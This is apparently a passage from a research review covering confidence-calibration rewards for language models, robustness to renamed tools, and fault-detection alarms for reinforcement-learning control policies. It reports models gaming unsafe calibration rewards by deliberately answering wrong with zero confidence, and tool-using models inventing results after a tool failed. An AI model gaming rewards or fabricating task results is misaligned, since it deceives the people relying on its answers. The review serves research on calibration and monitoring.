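Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can score perfectly by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell to zero. The logarithmic score, another standard penalty, can cause the same problem even with the correctness reward included, because it penalizes uncertainty more heavily. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct, given with 30% confidence, then earns about −0.31 on average, while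 an invalid answer given with 0% confidence earns 0. In a toy task with five options, a model trained with the logarithmic score gave the invalid answer almost every time, while one trained with the Brier version answered correctly 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version did not cause this collapse, although its accuracy was slightly lower.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards are safe from this kind of gaming. A Brier penalty is safe if its weight is no greater than that of the correctness reward. At twice the weight, an answer with a 0.3 chance of being correct, reported with that confidence, scores 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, while a deliberate error reported with zero confidence scores 0. They also report that models gamed unsafe rewards on practical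 datasets by choosing particular questions to get wrong.

Their analysis connects stated confidence with abstention. Suppose a quiz gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for an error, so that with t = 0.75 an error scores −3. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. Stating a confidence of q then means answering every quiz where t is below q and abstaining from the rest. Averaging the quiz score over all values of t, with weights 2(1 − t), gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

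### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues argued in March 2026 that a reward combining accuracy and calibration makes the model worse at reasoning, because the two aims push training in opposite directions. Suppose a model answers correctly half the time, with 95% confidence, and incorrectly the other half, with 90% confidence. Training for accuracy makes the right answer more common, so the average confidence rises. But the model is already over-confident, so training for calibration should lower it. Ma and colleagues prove that the two updates conflict whenever a model is over-confident and its confidence is positively correlated with correctness.

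The conflict can be milder than the proof suggests, because the proof assumes that the accuracy confidence should match stays fixed. If the right answer in the example goes from 50% to 60% of responses, average confidence rises from 92.5% to 93%, but accuracy rises by 10 points, so the gap shrinks from 42.5 points to 33. The proof also doesn't contradict the derivation above, because the derivation establishes what earns the most reward in the end, while the conflict concerns individual steps on the way there.

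The evidence is mixed on whether the combined reward lowers accuracy. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss. Accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1% on HotpotQA, where the margins of error are about 3 points, and from 72.9% to 72.7% on mathematics. Ma and colleagues found a noticeable loss when they trained Qwen3-8B on harder mathematics. Their method, DCPO, matched correctness-only training over five benchmarks and beat the combined reward by 4.3%. It also cut the original model's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128.

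DCPO rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and uses each reward to train only the corresponding part of the response. It also makes the confidence target steadier by using the group's accuracy on a question along with the 0 or 1 from each response. If two of eight responses are correct, the group's accuracy of 25% is a better measure of the question's difficulty than any single result.

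Tan and colleagues object that the DCPO reward is not a proper scoring rule, so a model may not get the highest reward by stating its confidence honestly. DCPO penalises the absolute difference between confidence and its target. If the target were only a single answer's score of 0 or 1, a model that was 60% sure would do best by stating 100%. Using the group's accuracy reduces this problem. Damani and colleagues had also tried a form of separation, taking a model trained for correctness and training it further on confidence alone. Its ECE was 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.25 elsewhere, slightly worse than with the combined reward, so separation does not always help.

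Another obstacle may be that models rarely state low confidence. In work from September 2026, Wang, Luo and colleagues found that three recent open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even before this kind of training. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries, and they prove that the update for each confidence value shrinks proportionally as the model states that value less often. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the combined reward, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, which means the model had adjusted its average confidence without getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. From an easier mathematics benchmark to a harder one, its success rate fell by 39.1% but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

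Their remedy is to train the model beforehand on supervised examples that teach it to use the whole range of confidence. The target for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own result, which is 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. For a question the model solves 20% of the time, a correct response gets a target of 60% and a wrong one gets 10%, so the average target is still 20%. This improved both calibration and ranking for five training methods, including DCPO and the combined reward, with comparable accuracy. The conflict between accuracy and calibration therefore looks more like a training difficulty than a fixed trade-off, at least for models of this size.

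### Tools with new names and new competitors

Many language models also act by calling tools. The prompt lists each tool's name, its description and the inputs it needs, and the model writes a call such as "forecast(city, date)" for a program to run. Providers rename tools, rewrite descriptions and add alternatives, often without changing what the tools do. If the names stay fixed during training, a model can learn to rely on them instead of the descriptions.

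An extreme example comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop in which a model acts through two commands, "search" and "click". In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) renamed the commands "find" and "press", and the average reward of AgentLM-7B, a model trained on recorded examples, fell from 78.9 to 5.5.

Most of their October 2026 study concerns reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on 3,920 examples of tool use and tested them on 2,501 single requests. The tests included 13 kinds of change absent from training. Some added typos to the request or misleading tools to the list. Others added a cheaper or faster equivalent of the right tool and gave the familiar name to the worse one. For example, a tool that looks up the origin of a religion kept its name but cost $0.210 per call, while an identical tool with "_1" added to its name cost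 $0.010. The user asked for the cheap or fast option in one version of these tests, and in the other only asked the model to describe the tools and their important properties before deciding.

| Model and training | Unchanged tools | Typing errors and misleading tools | Better tool added, preference stated | Better tool added, no preference stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, standard | 73.3% | 71.6% | 29.3% | 20.9% |
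| Qwen2.5-3B, varied tool lists | 74.0% | 71.5% | 51.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, varied lists and consistency penalty | 74.9% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, standard | 84.8% | 84.2% | 84.8% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, varied tool lists | 84.8% | 84.1% | 84.2% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, varied lists and consistency penalty | 85.0% | 84.5% | 84.6% | 73.0% |

The paper's abstract gives a loss of "nearly 25%" and a recovery of 10.5% without specifying whether these are percentage points or relative changes. They are almost certainly points, since standard Qwen3.5-4B fell from 84.8% to 60.2% in the last column, which is 24.6 points but 29% in relative terms. The abstract attributes the recovery to the full method, but that method recovered 12.8 points. The 10.5 figure seems to come from the row for training on varied tool lists.

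That 24.6-point loss is also the most debatable result in the table. The user never asked for the cheaper tool, so calling the familiar one is questionable rather than clearly wrong. When the user stated a preference, Qwen3.5-4B lost no points, but Qwen2.5-3B lost 44 even when the user explicitly asked for the better option, which is hard to justify.

Training on varied tool lists is a form of domain randomisation, but the consistency penalty is new. For each training example, the researchers replace the tool names with neutral labels such as "function_01". They make a second version of the list with different labels, a shuffled order and an inferior copy of every tool. Because they built both lists, they know which tools correspond. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities of calling each tool under the two lists. If the model calls the forecast tool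 90% of the time with the first list and 50% with the second, training pushes the second figure towards the first.

The penalty raised scores on changed tools by 0.4 to 2.7 points. Each version was trained only once, so chance could explain the smaller gains. Much of Qwen2.5-3B's improvement came from the neutral labels, which the method also needs when the model is in use. Neutral labels alone raised the standard model's score from 29.3% to 46.0% when the user had stated a preference. The same change lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy when the user had not stated one.

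Better scores on single requests did not clearly carry over to longer tasks. In simulated customer service for a shop, the standard Qwen3.5-4B scored 66.7 with unchanged tools and between 63 and 66 with changed ones. The version with the consistency penalty scored 57.3 and between 54 and 59. Its score fell less when the tools changed, but it was lower throughout. A small drop is therefore not enough reason to prefer a model.

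The penalised model was also slightly more likely to call no tool at all. In one of these cases, it described two tools, identified the cheaper one and asked whether to go ahead. This counts as a failure on the test, though many users would welcome the question.

### Learning from examples and learning from reward

In July 2026, Lv, Wu and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-7B to handle a wider set of changes, which they call the OpenAgent setting. One copy learned by imitating successful examples, and the other by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and proper format. Both used 12 tools to answer questions about places in Beijing, such as finding a location from a phone number. The researchers replaced the real names and numbers with random ones so that the model could not answer from memory.

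Lv and colleagues then renamed tools, gave them random labels, or kept a tool's familiar name but changed its description to forbid using it. The reinforcement-trained model made fewer invalid calls and kept more of its accuracy than the imitation-trained model, although both became more fragile as training went on. When a tool returned a message directing the model to a replacement, the reinforcement-trained model switched. The imitation-trained model often continued as if the original call had succeeded and invented the result. Lv and colleagues suggest that this model had seen only successful calls in training, so it had not needed to learn to read the replies carefully.

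Neither model could handle tools that had to be used in the opposite order from training, even though the descriptions explained the new order. Both also did badly when a necessary tool failed and nothing could replace it. The imitating model usually gave an answer without mentioning the error. The reinforcement-trained model often reported that the tool seemed to be unavailable but still made up an answer.

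Lv and colleagues point out that this last failure doesn't fit the usual pattern of over-confidence. The model's own text mentioned the problem. But every task in training had a solution, and a refusal never earned the reward for a correct answer, so the model had learned to finish the task anyway. A monitor could have caught this failure by reading the model's reasoning, but not from the final answer alone.

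Lv and colleagues tried to fix the imitating model by adding altered examples to its training data. After 800 training steps, the model trained without them was 50.4 points less accurate when a description forbade a familiar tool, and it refused only 0.2% of tasks that had become impossible. With the altered examples, accuracy dropped by 4.1 points and the model refused 99.6% of the impossible tasks. Each kind of example mostly fixed the failure it resembled. Examples of fatal errors alone raised refusals to 99.2%, but accuracy still dropped by 38.9 points when a tool was forbidden. Lv and colleagues did not try the remedy with reinforcement learning.

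### Checking the call before it runs

Some of these failures can be repaired without retraining. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, check each call against the current tool list before running it. If the tool's name is missing or a required field is wrong, the model gets a description of the error and another attempt. They tested this on Qwen3.5-9B after adding outdated examples to tool descriptions, renaming fields and adding similar tools.

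On 200 single requests, accuracy with the changed tools rose from 58.0% to 80.5%. Rerunning the request without describing the error raised it to about 61%, so most of the gain came from describing the error, not from the extra attempt. On 300 requests taken from conversations, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.3%. The check never made a correct call incorrect. In a later run, it added an average of about 3.5 seconds per single request.

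The check works because most of the failures produced an invalid or incomplete call. This was true of 65 of the 67 requests that the model had answered correctly before the change and failed afterwards. The check would not help in the cost experiments above, because a call to the expensive tool is valid. Extra tools caused most of the damage here, but they did almost none to Qwen3.5-4B in the tests by Tajdini and colleagues. The two studies added different kinds of tool and ran the models differently, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

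None of the three studies of tools compared the models' confidence with their results. The studies show when performance fell, but not whether the models were over-confident about the calls they got wrong.

### How far small open models are a guide

The models these researchers trained are all open and have at most 9 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are far more capable, and their developers may already reward calibration or train on changing tools, so the percentages here should not be applied to them. Older evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can worsen calibration in large models too. Damani and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as an example.

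The results on tools give some reason to expect newer models to do better. After standard training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 32.7 points lower with changed tools than with unchanged ones, averaged over the three groups of changes, while Qwen3.5-4B scored only 8.4 points lower. Size alone is a less reliable protection. With the full method and no stated preference, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 70.7%, slightly below the 4-billion-parameter version's 73.0%. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeated their test of single requests on a 35-billion-parameter model, it still got only 63.5% right with the changed tools, and 84.5% once the check was in place.

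## Which alarms detect which faults in a simulated lander

Checking whether a control policy's actions are valid rarely reveals a fault, because firing an engine is a valid action whether or not the engine works properly. An alarm has to rely on indirect evidence, such as unusual sensor readings or an action with an unexpected effect. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight such alarms on nine faults.

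The test case was LunarLander, a simulation in which a small spacecraft has to land gently. The policy receives eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, the tilt, the speed of rotation, and two that show whether each leg is touching the ground. At every step it fires the left, main or right engine, or none. The researchers trained one DQN policy, whose average return of about 230 counts as solving the game. Each detector learned from 30 normal flights and scored 20 flights for each fault. A flight lasted at most 500 steps, and the fault lasted from step 166 to the end.

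Five of the faults corrupted the readings: random noise, readings that dropped to zero, readings shuffled in time, a sudden jump to a different range, and readings that arrived up to ten steps late. The researchers edited these faults into recordings of normal flights, so the policy never received the corrupted readings. The other four faults changed the transition dynamics during the flight. In one, an engine command got stuck. In the other three, movements became larger than normal, either on every step, only on steps when the main engine fired, or gradually over 200 steps.

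### Scoring an alarm against a normal flight

A detector gives every step a score, and a higher score means stronger evidence of a fault. The alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold, so the numbers of detected faults and false alarms depend on the threshold the engineer chooses. AUROC, which the language-model studies used to compare the confidence of right and wrong answers, does not require choosing a threshold. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty step has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. If three normal steps score 1, 2 and 3, and two faulty steps score 2.5 and 4, the faulty step has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots the share of faulty steps detected against the share of normal steps that cause a false alarm at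 every threshold.

Taking a detector's normal scores from the part of the same flight before the fault can make the detector look better than it is. A lander starts high and ends near the ground, so its late steps differ from its early ones even when nothing goes wrong. A detector whose scores rise during every flight would get a good AUROC without detecting anything. Mittag and colleagues demonstrated this by scoring normal flights as if a fault had begun at step 166. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, had an AUROC of 0.812 on these flights.

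The main results therefore compare each faulty flight with a normal flight from the same random seed, using only the steps from 166 onwards in both. This "matched-time" comparison lowered the same detector's average AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539. A fault that changes the dynamics can make the two flights diverge after step 166, so the comparison also includes later consequences of the fault, such as the lander drifting off course.

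### How four of the detectors work

One detector measures how far the current readings are from normal ones. It learns the average of each reading and how the readings vary together, then computes the Mahalanobis distance:

z = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current readings, μ is their normal average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and which readings rise and fall together. The small term λI keeps the inverse stable. Suppose two readings normally have averages of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both are at 1, the score is about 1. If one is at 1 and the other at −1, the score is 20, although each reading is still only one standard deviation from its average.

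A dynamics model learns what normally follows each action. The version in the benchmark, known as PEDM, comes from Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. It uses an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts a range of possible next states for the current state and action. The detector draws many predictions ŝ′ from these ranges, waits for the actual next state s′, and takes the smallest error as its score:

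z = min ‖s′ − ŝ′‖²

If the detector uses the smallest error, one good prediction is enough for a step to count as normal. Haider and colleagues used five networks with 200 predictions each, and this rule worked better than using the average or the largest error. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) points out that such a detector can still miss an unfamiliar state if the dynamics there are unchanged.

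Ensemble disagreement also uses several networks that predict the next state, but it measures how much their predictions differ from one another:

z = (1/M) Σ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²

M is the number of networks, ŝₘ is the prediction of network m, and s̄ is the average prediction. The formula does not include the actual next state, so if an engine suddenly becomes twice as strong while the lander is in a familiar position, all the networks can agree on the old result and the score stays low. Haider and colleagues compared disagreement with prediction error, using the same networks on four simulated control tasks. Disagreement had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.74, and prediction error had AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.96. Haider and colleagues suggest that the networks often make similar, over-confident errors in abnormal conditions. For video streaming, Rotman and colleagues measured disagreement about policies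 and values rather than next states.

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method from 1954 for noticing a small change that lasts. It keeps a running total:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

At each step t, the detector adds the latest measurement eₜ to a running total and subtracts the measurement's normal average ν and an allowance k, called the slack. The total can't fall below zero, so a long normal period doesn't delay detection of a later fault. Suppose the normal average is 1, the slack is 0.5 and the threshold is 4. In normal conditions, the total tends to fall by 0.5 per step and stays near zero. If the average rises to 2, each step adds about 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the total reaches the threshold after about eight steps. If the average rises only to 1.4, the total still tends to fall by about 0.1 per step, so only a run of chance fluctuations could trigger the alarm. Reducing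 the slack to 0.2 would let the total reach 4 after about 20 steps at an average of 1.4, but it would also cause more false alarms.

### No detector was best for every fault

The table gives averages over the nine faults. The false-alarm column shows the share of normal steps that would trigger the alarm if the threshold were low enough to detect 95% of faulty steps. An uninformative detector would trigger on about 95% of normal steps. The delay column instead uses each detector's own threshold, which the researchers set from normal flights. A flight with no alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, the whole period after the fault began.

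| Detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model (PEDM) | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
| Statistics of recent readings, such as their spread | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| Density estimate (how rare the readings are in normal flights) | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2% | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder (how poorly a network reconstructs the readings) | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130.3 |
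| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |
| Divergence of similar trajectories | 0.539 | 74.2% | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 80.6% | 145.5 |

The best detector depended on the fault. Each row of the next table gives figures only for the detector with the highest AUROC for that fault.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Recent statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
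| Readings drop to zero | Recent statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Recent statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Jump to a different range | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Larger movements | Dynamics model | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| Stuck engine command | Density estimate | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
| Gradually larger movements | Dynamics model | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 |
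| Late readings | Dynamics model | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 |
| Larger movements only with the main engine | Dynamics model | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 |

Noise is easy to detect because a real lander moves smoothly. Its height changes little from one step to the next, so readings that jump up and down immediately increase the spread over a short window. Shuffling causes similar jumps even though each reading is genuine.

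Late readings are hard to detect because they are also genuine and still arrive in the right order. The heights and speeds they show are normal for a lander, so a measure of distance from normal states barely changes. The dynamics model can compare the late readings with the current engine command. But if the policy was firing the same engine a few steps earlier, the late readings still show the movement that this command would produce. The mismatch is probably clearest just after the policy has switched engines.

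The low score for the main-engine fault partly reflects how the benchmark labels steps. It counts every step after 166 as faulty, including those on which the main engine is off. If the engine fires on a quarter of those steps, and a detector always scores that quarter above any normal step but can't distinguish the rest from normal, its AUROC would be 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. This is close to the measured 0.636, so a detector could score near that level even if it recognised the fault whenever the engine fired. In the delay measurements, however, the dynamics model raised no alarm for this fault in any of the 20 flights.

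The density estimate is the best detector for the stuck engine command, even though the fault is in the controls and the estimate doesn't use them at all. Repeating the wrong command soon takes the lander into positions and speeds that are rare in normal flights, which the density estimate detects. Mittag and colleagues warn that this detection doesn't identify the engine as the cause.

CUSUM should have suited the gradual fault, so its average of 0.495 is surprising. The score is probably low because the benchmark's version adds up how far each reading is from its normal average. A lander close to the ground spends many steps in a row away from its average over the whole flight, so the total grows on normal flights too. When the researchers scored normal flights as if they were faulty, CUSUM had an AUROC of 0.637. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence against accumulating a better measurement,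 such as prediction error.

Detection depends on a fault's severity as well as its type. The dynamics model had an AUROC of 0.608 when the lander's movements were 15% larger than normal, and 0.927 when they were 2.2 times as large as normal.

### Why the best detector was also the slowest

The dynamics model had the highest average AUROC and the longest average delay. AUROC measures whether faulty steps tend to score higher than normal ones, but an alarm also needs a threshold. For the dynamics model alone, the benchmark set the threshold at the highest score on a held-out set of normal steps. One hard landing in that set could raise the threshold above the scores of most faults. When movements became larger, the detector based on recent statistics had nearly the same AUROC as the dynamics model (0.899 against 0.927), but it raised an alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for the dynamics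 model.

Haider and colleagues had already found that the best threshold rule differs between tasks. They compared the rules by F1 score, which combines the share of faulty steps detected with the share of alarms that are correct. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the highest normal score worked better as a threshold than the average normal score (0.92 against 0.62). On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the average worked better (0.83 against 0.60). HalfCheetah's episodes are five times as long, and a longer record is more likely to contain a few extreme scores.

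In a follow-up study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) changed the threshold rule. They set each threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores, so about 5% of normal steps triggered an alarm. The average delay was then 12.5 steps for the dynamics model and 182.5 for CUSUM. The faults and environments differed from those in the first study, but the threshold must account for much of a change this large.

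However, a delay of 12.5 steps is only a moderate improvement on chance. An alarm that went off at random on 5% of steps would have an average delay of about 20 steps and would almost certainly go off at least once during 166 normal steps. The comparison is only approximate because real false alarms tend to come in clusters, but a detector that is wrong on one step in 20 could not be used to hand control to a fallback policy every time it went off. The false-alarm figures at 95% detection may understate how useful the detectors are, because an operator usually needs one timely alarm per fault, not an alarm on nearly every faulty step.

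### What earlier benchmarks found

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built one of the first large benchmarks of this kind, with seven environments and eight faults. Four faults affected the sensors, and four changed wind, gravity or the agent's body. They avoided faults that made the policy crash at once, because crashes are easy to detect. Their detector predicts the next readings from all the earlier ones and uses CUSUM to accumulate the prediction errors.

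On LunarLander, a CUSUM detector that accumulated prediction errors had an AUROC of 1.00 for sensor faults and 0.82 for changes in dynamics, with average delays of only 5.1 and 6.7 steps. But it also raised false alarms on 7–8% of normal steps, and on about 10% across all the environments, which Danesh and Fern consider far too many for practical use. When they predicted further ahead, by 10 or 20 steps, slow sensor drift became easier to detect because small errors had time to grow, but a sudden sensor shutdown became harder to detect.

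Haider and colleagues tested their dynamics model on four tasks with minor and severe faults. For severe faults, which changed forces, body masses or actions by up to 100%, the AUROCs were 0.96, 0.93, 0.85 and 0.90. For minor faults, which changed them by about 1%, the AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.58, close to chance. The minor faults hardly changed the policies' rewards, so there was little need for an alarm.

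Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, found a serious gap in this approach. Most benchmarks add noise that is independent at each step, but a smudge on a camera lens causes similar errors for many steps in a row. They kept the amount of noise constant and changed only whether an error persisted. When errors persisted, the dynamics model's average AUROC was 0.59 for noise in the observations and 0.57 for noise in the state. Each step looked like ordinary noise, so a detector that judged one step at a time had little evidence of a fault.

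Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, examines the last ten readings together. It computes hundreds of statistics for each reading and gives them to an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that need fewer splits to isolate unusual points than ordinary ones. With strong persistent noise in Acrobot, a swinging two-part arm, DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.99, while the dynamics model had 0.50. They then added CUSUM to both detectors and aimed for false alarms in 1% of episodes, a far stricter standard than 5% of steps. DEXTER took 8 steps to raise the alarm and the dynamics model took 177. Their printed procedure, though, calculates the threshold from totals that can fall below zero and applies it to totals that can't. If the program does the same, the true false-alarm rate would be above 1%.

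*DEEDEE* showed that two statistics can do much of this work. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics with the average of the last ten readings and a measure of how similar the latest reading is to the other nine. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for the dynamics model and 20 minutes for DEXTER. These are some of the AUROCs from the paper (Reacher is a simulated robot arm):

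| Test | Dynamics model | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, medium persistent noise in observations | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Reacher, strong persistent noise in observations | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Reacher, medium persistent noise in the state | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Reacher, minor independent noise in actions | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Reacher, severe independent noise in actions | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

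Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why their detector works on persistent noise, although neither statistic measures persistence directly. Averaging probably explains much of it. The average of ten independent errors has a standard deviation about 32% as large as that of a single error, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. If each error has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, this rises to about 92%. The ten-reading average therefore varies much more once the noise starts to persist, even though the individual errors are no larger.

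The last row of the table gives a reason to keep the dynamics model. The model detects severe changes in the effect of an action almost perfectly, while the two window-based detectors do not. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of detector.

In nine of ten comparisons on the faults from Haider and colleagues, DEXTER surprisingly had a higher AUROC for the minor version of a fault than for the severe version. These tests compared scores before and after the fault within the same episode, so normal changes during an episode could have contributed to this result. Haider and colleagues had seen such an effect in their own tests, where several simple detectors scored far below chance because the robot's first movements looked more unusual than the fault. The 2026 follow-up found no significant drift of this kind in DEXTER's scores, but it used other environments.

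### From one policy to sixty

The first LunarLander study used one environment and one policy, so its ranking could easily have depended on that policy's behavior. The follow-up trained ten policies in each of six environments, including LunarLander, three simulated walking or running robots and a version of the game Breakout. It compared 15 detectors on the four faults that the researchers could apply in all six: random noise, readings that drop to zero, a jump to a different range, and stuck actions. The dynamics model stayed near the top with an average of 0.917, and DEXTER averaged 0.905. CUSUM averaged 0.740, well above chance on this easier set of faults.

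A new detector, ACTI, had the highest average, 0.958. It compares how well two models fit, one that predicts the next state and one that works backwards from the next state to the current one. Mittag and colleagues also tested a version with only the forward model. Its AUROC was not significantly different, and it raised the alarm about two steps earlier, so they recommend it instead.

Much of the benefit came from how the detector processes the scores. Averaging over the last 20 steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 for faults of medium severity, but added four steps of delay. Comparing each score with normal scores at the same step number added another 0.009. This comparison suits a lander that always starts in much the same way, but it would be hard to use with a heating controller that runs continuously.

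Late readings remained hard to detect on LunarLander, where ACTI had an AUROC of about 0.68 and Mahalanobis distance had 0.504. The researchers excluded another hard fault, the one tied to a single action, from LunarLander because that action was too rare or too common in normal flight for at least one of the policies they checked. All six environments were simulations, and every fault began at a fixed time.

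### Detecting a change is not the same as preventing harm

None of these results show that an alarm would come before the policy started to lose reward. Five of the nine original LunarLander faults could not reduce reward, because the researchers created them by corrupting recordings of normal flights. For the other four, they report how long the alarm took but not when the return began to fall. The results also don't show whether the policy was over-confident, because the detectors use readings and movements, not the policy's action probabilities or value estimates.

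Danesh and Fern found that the policy's average return on LunarLander fell from 213.5 to 185.8 with noisy sensors and to 81.0 with altered engine power. The sensor faults that their detector found easily were therefore less harmful than the changes in dynamics that it often missed. Haider and colleagues gradually increased a force on the Reacher arm and found that their dynamics model could detect forces that reduced the reward only slightly. This shows that the detector is sensitive to mild faults, but not that an alarm for a severe fault would arrive in time.

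As with video streaming on unfamiliar Wi-Fi networks, switching to a fallback policy after a harmless change can reduce performance more than the change itself does. On CartPole, the severe faults reduced the reward by only 2% on average, because the policy corrected for them, but the dynamics model still detected them with an AUROC of 0.96. The benchmark counts each of those alarms as a success. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) treats the effect of detection on a system's safety as a separate subject.

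## Alarms with guaranteed error rates, and alarms that watch reward

An alarm based on unusual inputs or movements often goes off at harmless changes, as the dynamics model did on CartPole, because it doesn't measure whether the policy can cope. An alarm based on poor results ignores harmless changes, but it can't go off until the policy has already done badly. A warehouse may accept a few dropped mugs in exchange for a reliable alarm, but someone flying a drone near people may not accept even one crash.

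### Testing a policy against its own guarantee

In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) count a change as a shift only if it raises the policy's expected cost. Each trial has a cost between 0 and 1. For a robot arm that picks up mugs, the cost is 0 if it lifts the mug cleanly by 10 cm and 1 otherwise, so the expected cost is the failure rate.

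They first train a policy with a proven upper limit on that rate, which covers all mugs of the training kind and not only the ones used in practice:

bound = training cost + √[ (D + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)) / 2m ]

Here m is the number of training environments, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. Training adjusts a probability distribution over policies and then draws one policy from it. D measures how far training has moved that distribution from its starting point. A smaller D means the policy has had less opportunity to memorise its training mugs. Training minimises the whole bound, so it balances a low training cost against a small D.

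The mug policy trained on 500 simulated mugs and had a bound of 0.1 with δ = 0.01. The printed formula gives at least about 0.14 for 500 mugs, so the 0.1 bound presumably comes from a tighter version of the theorem.

The alarm then compares new results with the bound. If the failure rate is still at most 10%, the probability of five or more failures in ten independent trials is at most about 0.0016. That many failures would be strong evidence that conditions have become worse, although 0.0016 is not the probability that nothing has changed. Repeated failures on the same awkward bowl are not independent, so five of them are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

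Farid and colleagues use a looser formula, p ≤ exp(−2n(c − b)²), where n is the number of trials, c is their average cost and b is the bound. For five failures in ten, it gives 0.04. The formula also works for costs between 0 and 1, such as how close a drone came to an obstacle, but it makes the alarm slower. For four failures in ten, the exact probability is about 0.013, but the formula gives 0.17, which is too high to trigger the alarm.

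A second version of the test sets an explicit limit on the false-alarm rate, which was 5% in the grasping experiments. It subtracts a margin for chance from the average cost and raises an alarm if the remainder exceeds the bound. It can also certify that conditions are no worse than in training, and it returns "unknown" when the evidence supports neither conclusion.

When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, both tests raised an alarm after four grasps in simulation and three with a real arm. They also placed real mugs over a progressively larger area. The alarm went off when the area was 0.5 metres across, but not at 0.4 metres or less.

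In the drone experiments, ignoring inputs helped this approach avoid raising alarms when performance had not worsened. On a simulated course with only four obstacles, the drone's expected cost was 0.02 lower than in training, and the cost-based tests flagged 0.1% of the test sets. Two standard detectors based on the policy's outputs, one of which uses its highest action probability, flagged 100% and 98.6%, because the outputs had changed considerably even though the cost had hardly changed. On harder courses, however, the standard detectors were better at picking up small increases in cost.

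Farid and colleagues also flew a real drone in wind from a fan, with ten flights at each setting. The policy chose a manoeuvre from a depth image, which doesn't show wind, so no detector based on its action probabilities could have detected the wind. The cost-based tests raised an alarm at full fan speed, about 5 metres per second. They raised none on a real course with narrower gaps, where ten flights gave about 81% confidence, below the required 95%.

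### Falling reward within an episode

Farid and colleagues wait until each trial ends, but Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, test the rewards while an episode is still running. This is difficult because rewards from neighbouring steps are related. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, rewards were correlated with rewards hundreds of steps later, and they varied much more in some parts of an episode than in others.

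A simple average treats every step as equally informative. Suppose luck adds L to the first reward of an episode and 2L to the second, and a fault lowers both by 1. Luck changes their sum by 3L, which can hide the fault. But if we subtract the second reward from twice the first, luck cancels out, and the fault lowers the result by 1.

Greenberg and Mannor find such combinations from a record of normal episodes. Their basic test uses

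s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

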